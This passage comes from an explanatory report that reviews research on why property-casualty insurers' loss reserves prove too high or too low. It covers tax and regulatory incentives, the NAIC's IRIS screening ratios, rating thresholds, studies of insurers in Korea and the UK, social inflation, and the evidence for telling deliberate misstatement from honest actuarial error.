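where t₁ and t₂ are this year's and next year's tax rates and *r* is the after-tax interest rate. In 1985, with a tax rate of 46 percent and an interest rate of 4.55 percent, Bradford and Logue put the gain at 2 cents per dollar. In 1986 the insurer knew that the tax rate would fall to 40 percent the following year, which raised the gain to 7 cents.

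The Tax Reform Act of 1986 briefly made over-reserving even more profitable. From 1987, insurers had to discount their reserves for tax purposes, counting a payment due in several years at less than its full amount. Under a transitional rule called the "fresh start", they could deduct the full reserve in 1986 but pay tax only on the discounted amount when they later released it. For a medical malpractice claim, the discounted value of a dollar was 69 cents, so the gain was

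> 0.46 − (0.40 × 0.69)/1.0387 = 0.19

or 19 cents for every dollar of over-reserving. Overstating the industry's losses on 1986 accidents by 10 percent would have saved insurers about $1.1 billion.

Congress recognized this risk and excluded increases that insurers made in 1986 to reserves for earlier accidents. Insurers could still raise their first estimates for 1986 accidents. The Treasury had proposed discounting as early as 1983, so insurers that expected the law could also have raised older reserves in 1985. The table compares the tax gain with how the estimates later changed. A ratio below 1 means insurers had over-reserved.

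| Line of business | Tax gain per extra dollar, 1986 accidents | Later estimate ÷ first estimate, 1985 accidents | Later estimate ÷ first estimate, 1986 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeowners' and other short-tail lines | $0.12 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Car liability | $0.12 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| Workers' compensation | $0.15 | 1.13 | 1.07 |
| Other liability | $0.16 | 1.16 | 0.87 |
| Medical malpractice | $0.19 | 1.21 | 0.86 |

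*Later estimates are from five years after the first.*

The ratio fell in every line, and most in the two lines with the highest tax gain. Insurers also raised their estimates for earlier accidents by an average of 11 percent in 1985, compared with 5 percent in 1984 and 6 percent in 1986. One would expect this timing if they anticipated the new law.

But the tax gain does not explain the differences between lines well. Workers' compensation had nearly the same gain as other liability, yet its ratio fell by only 0.06, against 0.29 for other liability. Insurers also continued to over-reserve heavily for malpractice, with a ratio of 0.79 for 1989 accidents, even though the gain was back to about 1 cent or less from 1988. Bradford and Logue had expected a return to the earlier pattern and saw no obvious tax explanation for its absence. They suggest that insurers may have had more taxable income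 after the reform, and so more reason to defer it.

The reform also coincided with an upheaval in liability insurance. In other liability, losses fell from 166 percent of premiums for 1984 accidents to 64 percent for 1986 accidents. Insurers that had just taken large losses may have become more cautious for reasons unrelated to tax. Ross Davidson, an insurance executive who commented on the paper, noted that new developments in costs and litigation can "give the impression that someone may have been cooking the books".

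Industry totals therefore provide only suggestive evidence on tax. Comparing companies is more useful because insurers in the same market can have different tax positions. *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error* makes such comparisons and finds that insurers raise reserves for tax purposes. The tax authority can refuse an unreasonably large deduction, which limits how much they can raise them.

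### Price regulation

Many US states regulate insurance prices, and researchers have disagreed about whether this leads insurers to under-reserve or over-reserve. Nelson (2000) argued that insurers under strict regulation want to charge a low price and under-reserve to persuade the regulator that the price is adequate. She found evidence of under-reserving. Grace and Leverty (2010), in *Political Cost Incentives for Managing the Property-Liability Insurer Loss Reserve*, instead consider the case where regulators hold prices below cost, so insurers gain from exaggerating their losses to justify a price increase.

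Grace and Leverty found that insurers with more of their business under strict price regulation reported higher reserves. Eastman explains that they attribute their disagreement with Nelson to her tests leaving out other influences on reserves. For example, if the insurers under strict regulation are also financially weak, they may under-reserve for that reason, and a simple comparison will make regulation look like the cause. Grace and Leverty's result is better supported because they allow for more of these influences. However, they still compare insurers that chose different markets, and states may regulate prices strictly because claims there are unusually expensive or hard to predict.

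Most of the effect came from insurers that were already under-reserving and did so less under strict regulation. Their reserves became more accurate because a second incentive counteracted the first. A small average error can therefore result from two substantial, opposing biases, and the error may return if one of the incentives changes.

### Inferring the motive from where the error lies

Researchers usually can't use an insurer's total reserve error to distinguish between motives that push it in the same direction. *How do insurance companies manage reserves?* (Goh, Kamiya and Lou, 2025) looks at how each insurer's error is spread across lines of business and accident years. The method relies on tax rules and capital rules treating some reserves differently from others.

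The tax deduction for an extra dollar of reserves depends on the discount factor that the tax authority assigns to each line and accident year. At the factors Bradford and Logue used for 1986 accidents, a dollar of car liability reserves counted as 89 cents and a dollar of malpractice reserves as 69 cents. An insurer that wants a larger deduction therefore has a reason to put excess reserves where the factor is higher.

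Risk-based capital rules, which set the minimum capital a US insurer must hold according to its risks, also differ by line, because they use a factor based on the industry's worst experience in each one. As a simplified example, if the rule requires 50 cents of capital for each dollar of reserves in one line and 20 cents in another, moving $10 million of reserves from the first line to the second lowers the required capital by $3 million. Total reserves and profit don't change, so a researcher who looks only at the total error would miss the shift.

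Smoothing should leave no such pattern, because reserves in every line affect profit equally. The three motives therefore have different predicted effects:

| Motive | Total reserves | Spread across lines | Spread across accident years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save tax | Matters | Matters | Matters |
| Meet capital rules | Matters | Matters | No predicted pattern |
| Smooth profits | Matters | No predicted pattern | No predicted pattern |

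Goh and colleagues analysed each company's reserve errors by line and year and found that tax and capital incentives affected both the total error and its composition. This is more specific evidence of motive than a shortfall alone, because a general mistake about inflation would be unlikely to follow the tax authority's discount factors at the companies with most to gain. But some honest errors also differ by line, so the test depends on separating the insurer's incentives from the difficulty of predicting each kind of claim.

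The method is less helpful for smoothing. An error with no pattern across lines could come from smoothing or an honest mistake, so researchers still need evidence that the error moves with profit. For tax and capital, Lou concludes in KeAi's *Strategic Reserve Management in Property & Casualty Insurance* (2025), a summary from the journal's publisher, that regulators should watch how insurers distribute their reserves, because manipulation may not show in the total.

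## Filing studies: weak insurers and regulatory limits

US regulators use a set of financial ratios to help decide which insurers to examine first, and most of those ratios depend on the insurer's own reserve estimate. A weak insurer can therefore look healthier by recording a lower reserve. Researchers broadly agree that weak insurers under-reserve more than strong ones, but they disagree about whether weak insurers do so to avoid regulators' attention.

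### How the screen works

Every insurer files accounts in each state where it holds a licence, and no state can study all of them as soon as they arrive. The NAIC's Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) helps states choose which to study first. It calculates a set of ratios for each insurer and flags any ratio outside a "usual" range, which the NAIC bases on the recent experience of insurers that failed. The *Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) Ratios Manual* (2024) lists 13 ratios for property and casualty insurers, covering premiums relative to surplus, profitability, liquidity and reserves.

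A single unusual ratio means little. The NAIC's *Industry Means and Median* (2025) lists each company's results for 2025. Allstate's main insurer has a surplus of $20.7 billion but still has a ratio marked as unusual, because an adjusted measure of its surplus grew by 27 percent, above the limit of 25 percent. The number of unusual ratios matters more. According to Eastman, insurers with four or more face further scrutiny. IRIS has historically had 11 or 12 ratios. In one version with 12, under-reserving improves eight, worsens one and leaves three unchanged.

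A hypothetical insurer has three ratios just outside the current limits. It lowers its reserve from $250 million to $248 million, which raises its surplus from $100 million to $102 million before tax.

| Ratio | Unusual if | Reserve of $250m | Reserve of $248m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net premiums ÷ surplus | 300% or more | 305 ÷ 100 = **305%** | 305 ÷ 102 = 299% |
| Change in surplus since last year | −10% or lower | 112 to 100 = **−11%** | 112 to 102 = −9% |
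| Two years' costs, less investment income ÷ two years' premiums | 100% or more | 598 ÷ 600 = **100%** | 596 ÷ 600 = 99% |

*Amounts in $ million. Bold marks an unusual value. The NAIC rounds to the nearest percent.*

If the insurer has two other unusual ratios, cutting its reserve by 0.8 percent reduces its total number of unusual ratios from five to two. An actuary's range of reasonable estimates can be far wider than 0.8 percent.

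Few insurers are this close to the limits, so the screen gives most companies no reason to understate their reserves. The median insurer in 2025 had net premiums of 29 percent of surplus, or 75 percent excluding zeros and extreme values.

The NAIC acknowledges that the tool "cannot identify a misstatement of financial condition". Three of the current ratios concern reserves. Two compare the insurer's latest estimate for old claims with its estimates from one and two years earlier, and the third uses past experience to project a current shortfall. But an insurer that delays correcting its old estimates keeps the first two ratios looking normal.

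### The first evidence

Petroni (1992), in *Optimistic Reporting in the Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, expected that the weaker a company was, the more its managers would gain from a low reserve. After controlling for economic factors that insurers could not influence, she found that weak insurers biased their reserves downwards relative to other insurers. Insurers close to attracting regulatory attention understated their reserves even more. Eastman explains that "close" meant close to a fourth unusual IRIS ratio, and that Petroni also found under-reserving when she measured weakness without those ratios.

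Her comparison is relative, and most insurers over-reserve. Eastman, Eckles and Halek (2017), in *Asymmetry in Earnings Management Surrounding Targeted Ratings*, found over-reserving in 61.9 percent of 18,680 firm-years from 1992 to 2008. A weak insurer's reserves could thus be biased downwards compared with its competitors' and still be enough to pay its claims. But the insurer would have given up the extra reserves that other insurers keep, when it was most likely to need them.

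### Recounting the ratios with hindsight

Petroni's finding leaves open how often under-reserving changes the outcome of the screen. To answer that, researchers have to work out which insurers would have had four unusual ratios if their reserves had been accurate:

1. They remove the reserve error from the insurer's original accounts, so an insurer that was $2 million short loses $2 million of surplus.
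2. They recalculate the ratios and count how many are unusual.
3. They compare this count with the one the insurer originally reported.

Gaver and Paterson (2004), in *Do insurers manipulate loss reserves to mask solvency problems?*, found that almost two-thirds of the insurers that would have had four or more unusual ratios with accurate reserves reported fewer than four. Four unusual ratios usually trigger intervention, so the screen missed most of these insurers. Unless regulators noticed the trouble another way, they would have intervened later than intended.

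The two-thirds figure does not prove manipulation, because honest errors can produce a similar figure. Suppose 50 insurers all report their honest expectations. Forty report $3 million more surplus than they need to stay below four unusual ratios, and ten report $3 million too little. Claims then cost half of the insurers $5 million more than expected, and the other half $5 million less.

| Reported result | Insurers | Would fail with hindsight | Would pass with hindsight |
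|---|---|---|---|
| Passed by $3m | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Failed by $3m | 10 | 5 | 5 |

With hindsight, 25 insurers should have failed, and 20 of them (80 percent) had reported a pass. The share is high even though no insurer cheated, because more insurers were just above the limit than just below it, so there were more passes that bad luck could turn into failures.

Gaver and Paterson's result is even more suggestive than this example implies, because most insurers in their sample over-reserved. If all 50 insurers had added $5 million of padding to their honest estimates and then reported the same positions, none of the 40 that passed would have failed with hindsight. For honest error to explain the real figure, the insurers near the limit must have had much larger errors than the rest, or much less padding, which is the bias that Petroni found.

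A sharper test would compare how often insurers move between different counts of unusual ratios. Honest errors should also move insurers from three unusual ratios to two, or from six to five, where the same rules apply before and after. If insurers care about the screen, they should move from four to three unusually often.

### The screen or the weakness

In *Property-Liability Insurer Reserve Error*, Grace and Leverty dispute the motive. Because under-reserving improves eight of the 12 ratios, any insurer that under-reserves will tend to have fewer unusual ratios, whatever its reason. A failing company might under-reserve to reassure its customers, lenders or rating agency, or because its managers want to keep their jobs or hope that next year will be better. In each case, the recount would show that the company had escaped the screen.

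They therefore tested the motives together and included each insurer's estimated probability of insolvency. According to Eastman, insurers with a higher probability under-reserved more. Grace and Leverty took this as a sign that weakness itself, and not necessarily the screen, leads insurers to under-reserve. The evidence for income smoothing also weakened once they allowed for the other motives.

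This way of separating weakness from the screen is limited because both measures come from largely the same numbers. Eastman and colleagues, who use a similar measure of weakness, estimate the probability of insolvency by regressing actual failures on the IRIS ratios, and the screen counts how many of those ratios are unusual. The measures differ mainly in that the probability rises gradually as the ratios worsen, while the screen changes abruptly at four unusual ratios. A regression can detect an effect of that threshold only if insurers just above and below it behave differently from what their weakness alone would predict. If few insurers are near the threshold, a real but modest effect could easily go unnoticed.

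Eastman cites a 1999 study in which Gaver and Paterson found that insurers' efforts to avoid unusual ratios changed after risk-based capital rules arrived in 1994. That change is hard to explain if only an insurer's weakness matters, so it gives some support to the view that regulatory limits matter too.

### Two ways to measure the error

Grace and Leverty also found that many earlier conclusions depended on how researchers had defined the reserve error. Researchers use two definitions, which Veprauskaite and Adams (2018), in *Leverage and Reinsurance Effects on Loss Reserves in the United Kingdom's*, property and casualty industry, set out side by side. The one used so far, in the ACE American example, is the KFS error, after Kazenski, Feldhaus and Schneider. The other is the Weiss error, which replaces the insurer's later estimate with the money it has actually paid:

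> Weiss error = losses as first estimated − payments on those losses by *n* years later

Suppose an insurer first estimates its losses at $100 million. Five years later, it has paid $85 million. It expects to pay another $17 million but ends up paying another $25 million.

| Measure | Calculation ($m) | Error ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| KFS error | 100 − (85 + 17) | −2 |
| Weiss error | 100 − 85 | +15 |
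| Error once all claims are closed | 100 − (85 + 25) | −10 |

The Weiss error treats unpaid claims as costing nothing, so it makes insurers look over-reserved, especially in long-tail lines. The KFS error avoids this bias, but it misses part of the shortfall if the insurer is still understating its reserves after five years.

Weak insurers could distort both measures. A company short of cash may delay paying claims, which would hide under-reserving in the Weiss error. It may also keep its later estimates low because it is still in trouble, which would hide under-reserving in the KFS error. The finding that weak insurers under-reserve is therefore probably not a result of how the errors are defined. Claims about a particular motive are less secure because they depend on smaller differences between companies.

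Gaver and Paterson used the KFS definition, so they recalculated the ratios with each insurer's own later estimate. If some insurers were still under-reserved at the time of that estimate, the recalculation missed some that should have failed the screen.

On the present evidence, Petroni's basic finding holds up well. So does the practical part of Gaver and Paterson's finding, that insurers that would have been flagged if their reserves had been accurate often passed. It is still unclear whether they were aiming for fewer than four unusual ratios. If they were, regulators could reduce the bias by making the threshold less predictable or less abrupt. But if weakness itself is the cause, weak insurers would keep under-reserving even without a screen.

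### A limit set by customers

Financial strength ratings offer another way to separate the effect of a threshold from the effect of general weakness. A.M. Best rates insurers' ability to pay claims, using grades such as A++, A- and B+. Many businesses will not buy from an insurer rated below A-. In earlier studies that Eastman and colleagues review, insurers lost business after a downgrade, particularly those selling mainly to businesses, and share prices fell further when the downgrade took the insurer below A-.

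Eastman and colleagues predicted each insurer's rating from features such as size, profitability, growth and use of reinsurance, and treated the most likely rating as the insurer's target. Actual ratings tended to move towards these targets over the next one, three and five years. Insurers rated below target under-reserved, but they found no sign that insurers rated above target managed their reserves.

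When Eastman and colleagues estimated insurers above and below target separately, they found an effect only for those below. Their first regression had put all insurers on a single scale, from far below target to far above, and suggested that those above target over-reserved. They suspect that a study of credit ratings in other industries reported manipulation in both directions because it made the same mistake of fitting one line to two different groups.

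Because the target ratings are estimates, under-reserving could cause a below-target rating rather than result from it. A.M. Best makes its own estimate of an insurer's reserves, so it may give a low rating because it has noticed that the reserves are too small. The simple averages also show no consistent pattern across combinations of actual and target rating, so the study's finding depends on its statistical controls.

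In a second, more convincing test, Eastman and colleagues set the target at A- for every insurer with more than 60 percent of its premiums in commercial lines, then repeated the test at 70, 80, 90 and 100 percent. Insurers below A- under-reserved in all five groups, and the estimated effect grew as the groups became more commercial. Among insurers that sold mainly to households, those below A- generally showed no significant under-reserving.

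Household insurers should have shown the pattern too if a low rating simply indicated a weak company that under-reserves, or if A.M. Best was marking down insurers with deficient reserves. The difference suggests that insurers respond to a limit when they would lose customers by crossing it. It doesn't prove that they respond to the IRIS limit, because losing corporate customers may hurt more than a regulator's questions.

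Commercial insurers may also have more room to misstate their reserves because their claims are often harder to predict, so the same motive could lead to larger errors. The study controls for the share of long-tail business, but the control is rough because it counts homeowners' insurance as long-tail.

Eastman and colleagues also assigned targets at random 250 times. In 8 percent of these runs, insurers below their random targets appeared to under-reserve by a statistically significant amount (at the 5 percent level). That is somewhat more often than expected by chance, perhaps because the rating scale has a top and a bottom, so an insurer with the lowest grade can never be above its target. But the result was far less consistent than with the real targets.

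### Korea

Other countries use different limits, so studies of their insurers help show whether the American pattern depends on IRIS. In *Discretionary Accounting for Loss Reserves in the Korean Property-Casualty Insurance Industry*, Kim and Lee (2003) studied 11 insurers from 1993 to 1995. Korean rules capped an insurer's yearly net premiums at 500 percent of its regulatory solvency margin, so a company with too little capital had to stop growing. The supervisor also graded each insurer AA, A, B or C.

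Kim and Lee compared the original reserve with the insurer's estimate two years later. The table uses the opposite sign from their paper, so a negative figure means under-reserving.

| How they divided the insurers | Stronger half | Weaker half | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's grade (AA or A against B or C) | +6.9% | −10.4% | 0.02 |
| Return on investments | +4.0% | −11.7% | 0.03 |
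| Operating expenses | +1.0% | −8.5% | 0.19 |
| Premiums relative to capital | −0.6% | −6.5% | 0.72 |
| Claims relative to premiums | −2.8% | −4.4% | 0.84 |
| Size | −3.3% | −4.0% | 0.93 |

The weaker group under-reserved more on all six measures, but only the first two differences are statistically significant. The difference is not clear for premiums relative to capital, the measure closest to the legal limit. The data therefore fit a general effect of weakness better than an attempt to stay within the premium cap.

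The supervisor's grade is a useful measure because it gives 30 of its 100 points to profitability. An insurer that honestly underestimated its claims would report more profit and tend to get a better grade. Honest errors should therefore have made the well-graded insurers look under-reserved, but Kim and Lee found the opposite.

The sample is very small, however, with 33 observations, three from each company, and an insurer that is under-reserved one year is likely to be under-reserved the next. Individual reserves ranged from 30 percent too high to 66 percent too low, so one or two companies could account for much of the gap. After two years, insurers had also settled only about 70 percent of their claims by value, so much of the "correct" figure still depended on the company's own judgment.

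Kim and Lee warn that very strict capital rules could backfire. A weak insurer that can't meet them has more reason to hide its condition and can take on more risk while it appears sound.

### The United Kingdom

Veprauskaite and Adams used a much larger sample of 1,386 firm-years from 151 UK insurers between 1991 and 2005. The UK didn't regulate insurance prices, which removes one of the competing motives in the American data. UK insurers could also discount some reserves for the time before payment, so managers had an extra assumption to choose. Veprauskaite and Adams measured weakness by leverage, an insurer's liabilities as a share of its assets, which averaged about 70 percent.

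Insurers with higher leverage were more likely to under-reserve, under both the KFS and the Weiss definitions. The understatement was only about 1 percent of reserves, but even that can matter for a highly leveraged insurer. If liabilities are 85 percent of assets and consist entirely of reserves, understating them by 1 percent raises reported surplus by almost 6 percent.

Above a leverage of about 90 percent, the pattern reversed and insurers over-reserved. Veprauskaite and Adams attribute this to pressure from the UK regulator, which could order a weak insurer to raise capital or add to its reserves. The idea that insurers stop understating reserves when a limit is out of reach explains only part of the reversal, because it predicts accurate reserves at the weakest companies rather than excessive ones.

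The reversal may be partly arithmetic, because reserves count as liabilities. Suppose two insurers each have assets of $100 million and true liabilities of $86 million. One reports accurately and shows leverage of 86 percent. The other over-reserves by $5 million and shows leverage of 91 percent. A sample of insurers above 90 percent would include only the one that over-reserved. Below that level, the same arithmetic makes the main finding harder to detect, because under-reserving lowers reported leverage. The finding that fairly weak insurers under-reserve is therefore more reliable than the reversal.

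The dates also make the regulator's role hard to establish. The powers that Veprauskaite and Adams describe come from a law passed in 2000, only five years before their sample ends. Before then, the UK monitored solvency with test ratios, much as US regulators had done before 1994. Comparing very highly leveraged insurers before and after the law would show more directly whether the regulator's pressure made them add to their reserves.

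## How much of the error is honest

US liability insurers have recently underestimated their claims by billions of dollars, and much of that shortfall looks like a shared mistake. *U.S. casualty insurance 2024 financial results* (2025), a report by the actuarial consultancy Milliman, puts adverse development on liability insurance at $3.7 billion in 2023 and $7.8 billion in 2024, after 17 consecutive years of favourable development.

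These totals understate the problem in some lines because they include workers' compensation, where claims keep costing less than insurers expected. The table shows Milliman's figures for 2024 and the NAIC's for 2025. "Other liability (occurrence)" includes general business liability and umbrella policies that cover accidents during the policy period, no matter when the claim arrives.

| Line of business | Revision in 2024 ($bn) | Revision in 2025 ($bn) |
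|---|---|---|
| Other liability (occurrence) | +10.0 | +7.3 |
| Commercial auto liability | +3.8 | +1.8 |
| Workers' compensation | −6.4 | −6.7 |

*A plus sign means adverse development.*

More adverse development is likely. William Wilt, an actuary at Assured Research, estimated that reserves for other liability were still $12.5 billion too low at the end of 2025, but that the industry's reserves as a whole were $20.7 billion too high (Insurance Journal, 2026). A general policy of understatement would be unlikely to produce that combination.

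### A trend that standard methods missed

The usual explanation is "social inflation", growth in claims costs beyond ordinary inflation caused by more lawsuits, broader definitions of liability and larger jury awards. Pipkorn, Kline and Brown (2026) give some idea of its size in *When the Past No Longer Predicts the Future*. In their hospital liability data, the share of claims that closed for more than $10 million rose from 0.05 percent in 2009–2013 to 0.28 percent in 2019–2023. They also cite a study in which lawyers were involved in 69 percent of auto liability claims in 2020 and 92 percent in 2024.

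The chain-ladder method falls behind such a trend even when the actuary applies it honestly. Suppose the growth factor from the first year to the second has been 1.50, 1.55 and 1.60 in the last three years, and the actuary uses the average, 1.55. If the trend continues, the next factor will be 1.65, so an insurer with $100 million of first-year claims will predict $155 million and end up with $165 million. A year later the average will have risen to 1.60 and the true factor to 1.70, so the prediction for another $100 million of first-year claims will again be $10 million too low.

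Pipkorn and colleagues tested how quickly standard methods would have caught up. For each of three lines, they pooled the filings of 20 large insurers from 2014 to 2024 and applied the chain ladder and four versions of the Bornhuetter-Ferguson and Benktander methods, which blend the chain-ladder result with the actuary's prior expectation. Some versions kept their original assumptions, while others updated them every year. For commercial auto and umbrella cover, updating almost always brought the estimates closer to the insurers' latest figures, but the updated estimates were still often too low. The results for hospitals were less clear.

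One of their examples gives a rough idea of how much of an error was avoidable. At the end of 2017, the insurers expected commercial auto accidents from 2016 to cost 72 percent of premiums. The five methods gave figures from 73 to 77 percent. By the end of 2024, the insurers had raised their own estimate to 79 percent. All five methods would therefore have missed at least two of the seven points by which the estimate rose. The other five are harder to excuse, since the chain ladder gave 77 percent. However, pooled data from 20 companies are much steadier than one company's, and an actuary who saw a single insurer's claims jump could reasonably have blamed chance.

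### Common errors and individual ones

It helps to split each insurer's error into two parts:

> reserve error = error common to the industry + the insurer's own deviation

When one company manipulates its reserves, it changes how far its own error differs from the error all insurers share, but it hardly changes the shared error unless the company is very large. If every insurer is 5 percent short because juries have become more generous, the shortfall is not evidence that any of them manipulated its estimates. An insurer that is 12 percent short in the same year still has to explain the other seven points.

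The common part of the error can also contain bias if all insurers have the same incentive at once, as they did before the 1986 tax reform. Milliman's history of casualty insurance shows how hard it is to rule out such bias. Insurers compete on price in a "soft" market, and prices rise in a "hard" one.

| Accident years | Market | First estimate of claims, % of premiums | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
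| 1997–2001 | Soft | 80s | 90 to 110 |
| 2005–2009 | Gradually softening | About 65 | 55 to 60 |
| 2010–2014 | Soft | About 65 | Nearly 68 |
| 2015–2019 | Very soft | 65 to 70 | 75 to 80 |
| 2020–2022 | Hard | About 67 | Approaching 70 |

Insurers can under-reserve in a soft market without intending to. They often base the first estimate for a new accident year on an expected percentage of premiums. If claims will cost $65 million and premiums fall from $100 million to $90 million because prices have dropped, the right percentage rises from 65 to 72. An insurer that doesn't notice how far its prices have fallen will still expect 65 percent and estimate $58.5 million, which is 10 percent too little. But price competition also gives insurers a motive to under-reserve deliberately, because a low reserve makes cheap policies look profitable.

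The years 2020 to 2022 count in favour of honest error. Insurers had raised their prices, and in earlier hard markets their cautious first estimates had usually proved too high, but this time they proved too low. Everest, a reinsurer, raised its US other liability reserves by $1.23 billion in 2024. Its finance chief said that the pandemic had masked social inflation and that a backlog of claims was moving through the courts, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US liability lines report significant adverse reserve development in 2024* (2025). Industry revisions to the three latest accident years rose from $603 million in 2023 to $4.71 billion in 2024. That fits a backlog, but it would also fit managers who had put off bad news until their competitors were reporting it too.

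Individual insurers' results varied widely. Carrier Management (2026) describes a list of 20 insurers in other liability for 2025, half with adverse development and half with favourable. Liberty Mutual's was adverse by $1.3 billion, and Swiss Re's was favourable by more than $700 million. Risk & Insurance's *Liability Insurers Face Unexpected Reserve Headwinds in Recent Years* (2026) reports that S&P's analysts attribute such differences to the companies' mix of business, the courts they face, how cautious their earlier reserves were and their "attachment points".

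An excess policy pays only the part of a claim above a set amount, called the attachment point. If the attachment point is $5 million and a typical large claim grows from $6 million to $7 million, the claim rises by 17 percent but the excess insurer's cost doubles, from $1 million to $2 million. Two equally honest insurers can therefore have very different errors after the same unexpected rise in claims. Comparing insurers within a single year removes the error they share but not this difference, so researchers also have to match companies by the kind of business they write.

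### Revisions that keep going the same way

If an estimate uses everything the insurer knows, nobody should be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because an actuary who expects to raise the figure next year should raise it now.

Beaver and McNichols (1998), in *The Characteristics and Valuation of Loss Reserves of Property Casualty Insurers*, found that US insurers' revisions were substantially serially correlated, so one year's revision helped to predict the next. They concluded that reported reserves do not fully reflect available information, which they considered consistent with managers using their discretion. Investors seemed to notice at least part of this, since the following year's revision helped to explain a company's market value even after allowing for its reported profit and net assets.

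Serial correlation shows that insurers leave information unused, but it doesn't show why. Suppose an insurer records $100 million for claims that will cost $140 million, then closes half the remaining gap each year. Its estimates, in millions, are $100, $120, $130 and $135. A manager who knew the true cost from the start might choose these estimates to avoid reporting one terrible year. An honest actuary who gave equal weight to last year's estimate and to new data pointing to $140 million would produce the same numbers.

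A run of bad luck can also look like serial correlation in a short sample, particularly if the same surprises hit every insurer. Pipkorn and colleagues found that estimates rose year after year in all three lines of business they studied. A hundred insurers that miss the same trend provide much less evidence than a hundred that err independently.

### Judgement when nothing is at stake

Experiments can show whether actuaries update slowly when they have nothing to gain from a low number. In *Bias, guess and expert judgement in actuarial work*, Tredger, Lo and colleagues (2015) asked actuarial practitioners at two presentations to estimate how many losses a line of business would have in a year. Each participant saw 5 or 15 years of one company's data and a summary of ten comparable companies' experience. They also learned that the company's current assumption was the average of its own data.

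In one example, the company averaged 11.2 losses a year over five years. The market survey gave a middle estimate of 10.28 and a 95 percent range from 8.72 to 12.66. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence, gives the company's data a weight of

> Z = n / (β + n)

where *n* is the number of years of company data and β is larger when the outside estimate is more precise. The range in this example implies a β of about 10, so the company's five years deserve a weight of about a third and the best estimate is roughly 10.6. With 15 years of data, the weight would be about 60 percent.

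Of the 38 practitioners in the first audience, 61 percent ignored the outside evidence completely. Only 24 percent weighted the two sources at all, and most of those picked a number in between. The weight practitioners gave the company's data did not differ detectably between those who saw 5 years of it and those who saw 15. A second audience of 18 did the task just after training on cognitive biases, and their answers did not differ significantly from the Bayesian ones. This is weak evidence that training works, because the group was small and the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two audiences.

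Tredger and colleagues suggest that participants may have been anchored, staying too close to the first number they saw. *Ignorance of Crowds* (2022), a study of insurers' filings, describes insurers giving too much weight to prior expectations and too little to their own emerging claims data. In both cases, people stick with the figure already in use. If insurers share the same prior expectations, their errors will not cancel out in the industry total.

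Harrison and Burdo's *Actuaries are human too!* describes an exercise closer to the problem of claims inflation. In May 2022 the consultancy LCP asked about 100 actuaries to predict UK consumer price inflation and inflation in several types of insurance claim. Although no company's profit depended on the answers, the forecasts implied that the cost of motor damage claims would outpace consumer prices by only 0.1 to 1.8 percentage points, much less than in the past.

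Neither exercise tested motivated reasoning, the tendency to find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion one wants. A test would have to give some participants a reason to prefer a low estimate and others a reason to prefer a high one. The exercises do show that actuaries can make the kind of mistake that leads to slow revisions even when they have no reason to prefer a high or low estimate.

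### The chief executive's part

Some of the differences in reserve errors between insurers are associated with who runs them. Eastman found evidence of a personal reserving style among chief executives who had run at least two US property and casualty insurers between 1992 and 2006. Who ran a company helped to explain its errors even after he accounted for the company's characteristics. However, boards may choose executives to suit a strategy, so part of the apparent personal style could reflect the company's strategy instead.

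A persistent reserving style could reflect either optimism or a willingness to shade the estimates. Berry-Stölzle, Eastman and Xu (2018), in *CEO Overconfidence and Earnings Management*, found that insurers with overconfident chief executives reported relatively low reserves. They inferred overconfidence when executives kept stock options long after it would pay to exercise them, which suggests they were unusually sure that the share price would rise.

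*CEO Overconfidence or Private Information?* disputes that interpretation. In its sample of US property and casualty insurers, companies whose executives looked overconfident on such measures took less risk and performed better, so the executives may have known that their companies were sound. Such knowledge can't fully explain reserves that prove too low, because good private information should make reserves more accurate. A stronger objection is that executives who keep large holdings of options also gain more from a high share price, so the measure may reflect a financial incentive to under-reserve as well as optimism.

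### What actuaries and finance chiefs report

Actuaries regard pressure on their estimates as a serious problem. More than 3,300 members answered a survey for the American Academy of Actuaries' *New Report on Actuaries' Perceptions of Key Ethical Issues Facing Profession* (2015). Their top concern was pressure from management or clients to select inappropriate assumptions in pricing or reserving. The respondents came from all areas of actuarial work, not only property and casualty insurance, and the ranking doesn't measure how often actuaries give in to the pressure. Carrier Management (2015) reported a separate survey of insurance professionals in which 41 percent named pressure to meet business objectives as the main obstacle to keeping their ethical standards.

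Finance chiefs have estimated how common earnings management is, though not for insurers in particular. For *Earnings quality*, Dichev, Graham and colleagues (2013) surveyed 169 finance chiefs of public companies and interviewed 12. The finance chiefs believed that about 20 percent of firms manage their earnings in any given period, and that 40 percent of earnings management lowers profit, which fits the over-reserving in insurers' filings. In *The Misrepresentation of Earnings* (2016), based on nearly 400 finance chiefs, the same researchers report that earnings were distorted by an estimated 10 percent at companies that were still following accounting rules.

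These are opinions about other companies, so they may reflect gossip and well-known scandals. The 20 percent figure is also hard to apply to insurers, which have more room to adjust profit but must file the later corrections.

### How long to wait

The measured split between honest and deliberate error also depends on how long researchers track claims. The usual five-year window goes back to a study of car injury claims from 1944 to 1961, when 97 to 100 percent of claims would have settled within five years. *Empirical Evidence for Alternative Loss Development Horizons* notes that liability insurance has since become a larger share of the business, and its claims take longer to pay.

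Insurers raised their casualty estimates by $15.8 billion in 2024, and $5.4 billion of that related to accidents from 2018 or earlier. A researcher who judges the reserves of 2018 by the estimates of 2023 would miss all of that $5.4 billion. But waiting longer lets more unforeseeable court rulings and inflation into the measured error. Researchers also make mistakes. *Anatomy of an Error* (Barth and Eckles, 2018) reports that a material mistake in defining and measuring reserve error had spread through recent papers, including peer-reviewed ones.

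### Telling intent from optimism and luck

The common shortfall in liability insurance since 2015 is probably mostly honest, given how far standard methods lagged behind claims costs. For an individual insurer, the size of the error can't settle the question. Other observations are more useful:

| What to observe | Intent | Optimism | Bad luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded reserve compared with management's private estimate | Lower when a low figure pays | The same | The same |
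| Prices | Reflect the higher private estimate | Reflect the low estimate | Reflect the low estimate until the surprise |
| Later revisions | Slow, and timed to suit reported profit | Slow, whatever the profit | No predictable direction |
| Executives' own shares | They sell before the correction | They hold or buy | No pattern |
| A change in tax, pay or capital rules | The bias moves with the reward | The bias stays | No bias to move |

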